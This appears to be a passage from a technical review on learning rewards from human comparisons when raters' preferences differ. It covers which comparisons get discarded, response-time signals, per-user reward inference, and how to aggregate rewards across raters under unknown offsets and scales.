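The method discards every comparison on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any method that trains the language model directly on comparisons and is sure to find the right answer with enough data must also discard these comparisons. Fitting a separate reward to each type and then averaging the rewards avoids this waste, but takes more resources to train.

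Other kinds of data may be easier to collect. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time each rater takes to answer as evidence of how strongly they feel. If the reward is linear in known features, this is enough to estimate the average preference of anonymous raters. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether one model can infer a new person's reward from a few of their comparisons, which would let a chatbot adapt to each user.

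Even if we knew each rater's reward exactly, we would still have to choose how to combine the rewards. Comparisons determine each person's reward only up to an added constant, which rules out some obvious methods, such as choosing the reply whose least satisfied rater has the highest reward. Shirali and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the raters' rewards ranks replies independently of these constants. Chidambaram and colleagues instead compare whole policies and minimise the largest loss that any group suffers relative to its own best policy. The constants cancel in that comparison. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes a third option, Hollender and Kraiczy's method, which reweights the standard training objective so that it follows majority preferences when these form a consistent ranking.

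Adding up rewards or comparing losses across people also requires a common scale, but choices determine only β times the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reviews models that give each rater a different β. If the rewards differ too, however, a careful rater with mild preferences looks the same as a careless one with strong preferences. Averaging the fitted rewards therefore gives more weight to people who answer consistently, whether or not they care more about the outcome.
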